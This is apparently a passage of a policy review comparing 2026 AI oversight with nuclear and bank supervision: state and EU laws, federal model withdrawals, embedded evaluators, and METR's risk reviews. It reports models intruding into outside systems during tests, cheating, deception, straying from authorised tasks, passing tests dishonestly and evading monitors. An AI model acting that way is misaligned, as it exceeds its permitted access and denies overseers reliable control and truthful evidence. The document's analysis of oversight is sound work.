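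The most promising answer is to rely on safeguards that would work even if the model were untrustworthy. A containment building holds back radiation even if the operators have misjudged the state of the core. Similarly, a developer can limit which systems a model can reach, require a person to approve dangerous actions, and have separate software monitor the model. These limits make a model less useful, and a capable one may find ways around them. A monitor built from the same model could also share its faults. Still, a regulator can test these safeguards by attacking them, so they are a better basis for approval than the model's good behaviour in an examination.

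### Tracing harm and learning from small failures

A radiation leak usually comes from a plant that investigators can identify. But a criminal who attacks a power grid might use several AI models, including one that a stranger modified after its developer published it. Victims would struggle to show which company's model contributed to the attack, or whether the criminal would have succeeded without it. Accidents are easier to trace when a company's own system causes them and the company keeps records.

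Hatz describes proposals to adapt nuclear liability law to AI. Claims would go to the developer, as they go to the plant operator under nuclear law, and a limit on liability would be combined with compulsory insurance or a government guarantee. These rules would remove some arguments about fault, but someone would still have to identify the model that caused the harm. They would also carry over Price-Anderson's weak incentive to prevent the largest losses. Insurers know even less about AI disasters than about meltdowns, so their premiums would be partly guesswork.

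Courts could strengthen the incentive by charging developers extra for accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose one kind of failure causes 1,000 minor accidents for every disaster costing $1 trillion. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident would make them pay for the disaster in advance. But no court could know the ratio accurately, and the method fails if disasters come without smaller accidents first.

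AI produces many small failures, which is an advantage over reactors. METR found many cases of cheating in a single model, and engineers can often rerun a failure repeatedly, which is impossible with a reactor accident. One work in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report, to avoid arguments after an embarrassing one.

Lessons from a fault may not stay useful for as long in AI. When a valve stuck at one reactor, operators of every plant with the same design could learn from it for decades. AI developers replace their models much more often, and may learn little about the next model from a fault in the current one. The worst failure might also come without warning, if a model capable of deception hid the behaviour that a reporting system needs to find.

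### Rivalry between companies

American electricity companies policed each other through INPO partly because an accident at one would hurt them all. AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, which would probably bring strict laws for everyone. But they compete directly for customers and staff, and each can gain a great deal by being first.

Suppose five equally matched companies are racing to build a system worth $50 billion to the winner. Three months of safety work would cut the chance that the system causes a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A disaster would cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $5 trillion. If only one company skips the work, its chance of winning rises from 20 to 40 per cent, which is worth $10 billion. The extra risk costs it at most $1 billion, so it skips the work. If all five skip it, each again has a 20 per cent chance of winning,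 but the expected loss to everyone else has risen by $50 billion.

A binding rule for all five companies would remove the advantage of skipping the work, but a voluntary promise might not, because each company would worry that the others were breaking it. The research on technology races that Hatz reviews suggests that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that safety research can increase the risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.

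Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about cooperation. They found that industry groups had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and they drew eight lessons from those industries and made recommendations for AI groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Aviation answers the argument from rivalry better than nuclear power does, because airlines compete fiercely and still share hazard reports. Both industries also had public regulators that could ground an aircraft or close a plant, so their records provide little evidence about voluntary action without such a regulator.

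AI companies also have a reason for secrecy that airlines mostly lack. Details of how an AI model works may help a rival build a better one, whereas a report about a confusing approach to an airport does not help a rival airline win passengers. For example, Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but the redactions left outsiders unable to check the reasoning. A public supervisor with a duty of confidentiality could see such evidence without publishing it, as bank examiners do.

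Experts surveyed by RAND, an American research institute, were pessimistic about compulsory measures. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 specialists in the United States to judge 11 kinds of policy over three rounds. The specialists rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors last.

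These answers are weak evidence about what would reduce risk, because the experts were judging political feasibility as well as desirability, and an effective policy can be hard to pass. They also answered in January and February 2025, when models could complete only much shorter tasks than they can now and federal action seemed unlikely. In a separate study, RAND researchers examined seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They questioned whether self-regulation would be adequate for AI under competitive pressure, but also warned that overly strict rules could harm small firms and American competitiveness.

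### Rivalry between states

A national rule cannot stop a race with companies in another country. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most works in Hatz's review that discuss the idea express doubt that anyone could simply copy the agency. The agency has often struggled to enforce its findings, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI changes faster than international bodies do.

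Political conditions matter at least as much. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, once the two powers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Some scholars conclude that China and the United States are unlikely to limit AI until they have a similar understanding of what each gains from restraint.

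Secrecy would not give the leading country much time to work on safety. Soviet spies obtained important ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. One historical study therefore warns governments against postponing safety research until just before a dangerous system is ready, because rivals would be close behind.

Rival states can cooperate on safety. The United States shared some nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, even though both sides feared revealing too much. Complicated technologies were harder to share, because helping the other side use them required close contact and trust. AI safety methods will probably be hard to share for the same reason. Another proposal is for each power to deter the others from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Such threats, like the strikes on Iran, could lead governments to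 hide their sites.

The most practical plans for inspection focus on chips. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, few companies can make them, and inspectors could count them in data centres. One study of nuclear arms control concludes that this could make verification for AI about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if governments prepare the methods in advance. Supporters of chip controls accept that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips give off no radiation that detectors could find, and others can use a published model without repeating the training.

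The threshold would also have to keep falling. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to build a model of a given ability. Inspectors would have to keep adding smaller data centres to their list until there were too many to visit.

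## AI oversight in 2026 measured against the same features

As of December 2026, no American agency licenses or inspects frontier developers the way the NRC licenses and inspects reactors. The companies answer to a few state laws, a European law, federal pressure without published rules, and their own promises. Outside evaluators have started to work inside two of the companies.

### State laws and the EU AI Act

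California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and has long experience of examining companies.

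Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028.

None of the three laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. An earlier version of the New York act would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that ban. The fines are small too. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

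The laws also depend heavily on what each company writes in its framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reviews several complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One is that Anthropic no longer promises to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are acceptable. Another is that a second framework it wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable aim while nobody knows the right rules, but it lets a company reduce its legal duties by editing its own framework. California requires companies to publish and justify important changes, so outsiders can at least see them.

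Congress could also override the state laws. Calvin's list includes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A company whose model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train must test it, reduce any systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

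These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet on whether the Commission will use them against a popular product. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The Commission's AI Office promotes European AI as well as policing it, whereas the US Congress separated those two roles for nuclear power in 1974.

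Fixed computing thresholds leave gaps in both the European and Californian rules. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, took too little computing to reach either threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but it has to notice the danger first.

### Federal control without a licensing law

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*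 (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The withdrawal is the best evidence that a government can order a frontier developer to stop. Anthropic's models went offline for 19 days even though the company had strong commercial reasons to resist. By that measure, the American government has shown more willingness to act than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

However, it lacks most of the other parts of a licensing system. An applicant for a reactor licence knows what it has to prove, and members of the public can contest the application. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell what a model has to pass or rule out political motives in the decision. Anthropic had recently clashed with the Department of War, a dispute that Amodei counts among the company's costly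 stands for safety. A published standard would guard against officials rejecting the company's models over a grudge or approving an unsafe model as a favour to its developer.

AI oversight has no independence from politicians. Since October, a White House task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" has led federal AI policy. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The president could always dismiss the director, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* he can dismiss the chairman too. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force has to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet, so policy may change when one of them prevails.

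### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from 29 September 2026. It set out four commitments without deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
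- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

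The accord is voluntary, and Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies will also hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for an auditor to check. Each company chooses its own auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the client. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the AI accord has no equivalent.

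Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can audit these companies properly yet. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that standards can develop. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar questions about the science and about the evaluators' independence. Until standards exist, each auditor will have to decide what is safe, much as the early steamboat inspectors did.

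### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Six METR employees have since started working inside the company, with desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of Anthropic's AI research, and used that right on most of the key evidence.

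METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of the company's AI research this autumn, apart from free use of Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

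Large American banks also pay fees towards their own supervision, so payment does not fully explain why bank examiners have more authority. But a bank can't withhold the fee from an agency that criticises it, or send the examiners home. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges adds that METR is too small, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR has disclosed.

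Gyges's answer is too sweeping, because METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic, and Anthropic would look terrible if it expelled METR afterwards. The ordinary pressures of capture still apply, since evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to choose gentler words, and nobody outside would know. The staffing criticism is fair, as METR's assessment this autumn took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, far less than the year-round teams at the largest banks.

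### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements the company signed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, a common safeguard when inspectors may hope to work for the firms they inspect.

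Each assessor has a limited task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program looks much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but is glad that OpenAI is doing it at all, voluntarily and with credible partners. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would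 detect it (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Apollo could say this because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Other evaluators should insist on the same right, since a reassuring report means little if readers do not know what the evaluators were unable to see.

The table compares both arrangements with bank supervision.

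| Question | Examiners at a large bank | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what they may see? | Their agency, under federal law | Anthropic | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor |
| Who can redact their findings? | Not the bank, though the public rarely sees them | Anthropic, for any non-public information in the November assessment | OpenAI, for confidential information |
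| Who can end their access? | Their agency | Anthropic | Apollo's access ends after four months, Transluce's after six weeks |
| Who can order a stop? | Their agency | Nobody at METR | None of the assessors |

AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose ratings are secret. METR publishes its conclusions while the AI company can still respond, whereas the public learned of examiners' unresolved warnings to Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank failed.

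### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative outside evaluation so far is METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report is structured as a safety case, with numbered claims and evidence for each. Its longest chapter covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm. It rated the risk as low. That was one step up from the "very low" of its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

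In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

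This conclusion is much less reassuring than the word "low" implies. Limited capability protects people from a misaligned model much as low power protected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant when a valve stuck open in 1977, and this protection is disappearing quickly. At the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks that models can complete grew about two and a half times between mid-July, when the review period ended, and early December.

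METR wrote this review under weaker terms than its staff at Anthropic have now. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. That is good evidence of Anthropic's honesty, although it does not guarantee that the company will tolerate the next critical review. METR could only publish its conclusion, whereas a nuclear regulator that reached the same conclusion about a safety case could have refused a licence until the operator produced a better safety case.

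A second review, in November, covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond human control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which the company had updated since its previous report. A company may have good technical reasons to revise such a threshold, but a reactor owner would need the regulator's permission to make a comparable change.

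### Four intrusions and a late discovery

AI companies report some near misses. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems on three occasions during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the models with internet access.

Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 records of the models' work. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff found a fourth intrusion, from January, in a batch the search had missed. They then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Preparing for an outside review had therefore helped Anthropic find the fourth case before METR read anything. All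 four intrusions happened in tests built by the same partner, so one mistake had broken the isolation of many separate tests.

Calvin's list also includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the intrusions were best explained by misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, a position the company later retreated from. The cause matters because a configuration error calls for better checks on the network, while a model too ready to break into systems needs different training.

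State law probably would not have brought these cases to light. California defines a critical safety incident mostly by harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The definition also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, even if nobody is hurt. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year, similar to the aviation system. However, aviation's most useful reports concern events that harmed nobody.

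### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

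OpenAI gave up a release while competing closely with Anthropic and Google. This is evidence of restraint, because the example of five racing companies implies that each would skip safety work if it could gain a lead. The failed test is also more believable than a pass would have been, since a model that recognises tests can pass them dishonestly but has little reason to fail them.

But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or strays from its task, just as an electricity company does not want a reactor that keeps shutting down. A flaw that caused a disaster once in 100,000 uses would bother hardly any customers, so shelving a model over it would be a much harder decision. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so the delay was also short. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results for both models. Outsiders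 seldom hear that a model barely passed, although they do hear when one is shelved.

### Scores for each feature

In the table, "on paper" refers to laws, orders and signed commitments, and "in practice" to what companies and officials have done.

| Feature | On paper | In practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from industry | Partly | Partly | METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic can end its access. |
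| Independence from politicians | No | No | The president can dismiss both leaders of the federal task force. |
| Competent staff | Partly | Partly | Skilled evaluators work inside two companies, but only six of METR's are at Anthropic. |
| Power to order a stop | In the EU | In the US | The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline for 19 days. |
| Honesty | Partly | Partly | California protects whistleblowers, but companies can redact evaluators' evidence. |
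| Approval in advance | No | Sometimes | OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. |
| Exposure to losses | Weak | Untested | No state or EU law on frontier models requires insurance against a catastrophe. |
| Learning from near misses | Partly | Partly | Anthropic disclosed four intrusions that state law probably did not oblige it to report. |
| International inspection | No | No | No treaty lets inspectors into any country's AI developers. |

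The biggest difference from banking is that the people who know the most about the models cannot restrict them. METR's staff can see how Anthropic trains and monitors its models but cannot delay them. The Commerce Department can take a model offline but has published no standard for doing so. A bank examiner works for the agency that can restrict the bank, so a worrying finding can quickly reach someone with the authority to act, even if that person hesitates.

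The governments could connect the two without creating a new agency. For example, New York's AI office or the European Commission could require companies to answer an evaluator's criticisms by a fixed date. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could also have to report serious dangers to the state, as well as to the company that hired them.

Companies' exposure to losses from their AI systems is increasing slightly in Europe. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules will treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove negligence. This helps with moderate harms that victims can trace to one company, but not with a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

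The British government's AI Security Institute comes closest to foreign inspection. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and reported an incident in which the model behaved in ways nobody had approved. But it tests American models only because the companies agree. In that respect it is more like the IAEA's safety review teams, which visit governments that invite them, than the inspectors who check nuclear material.
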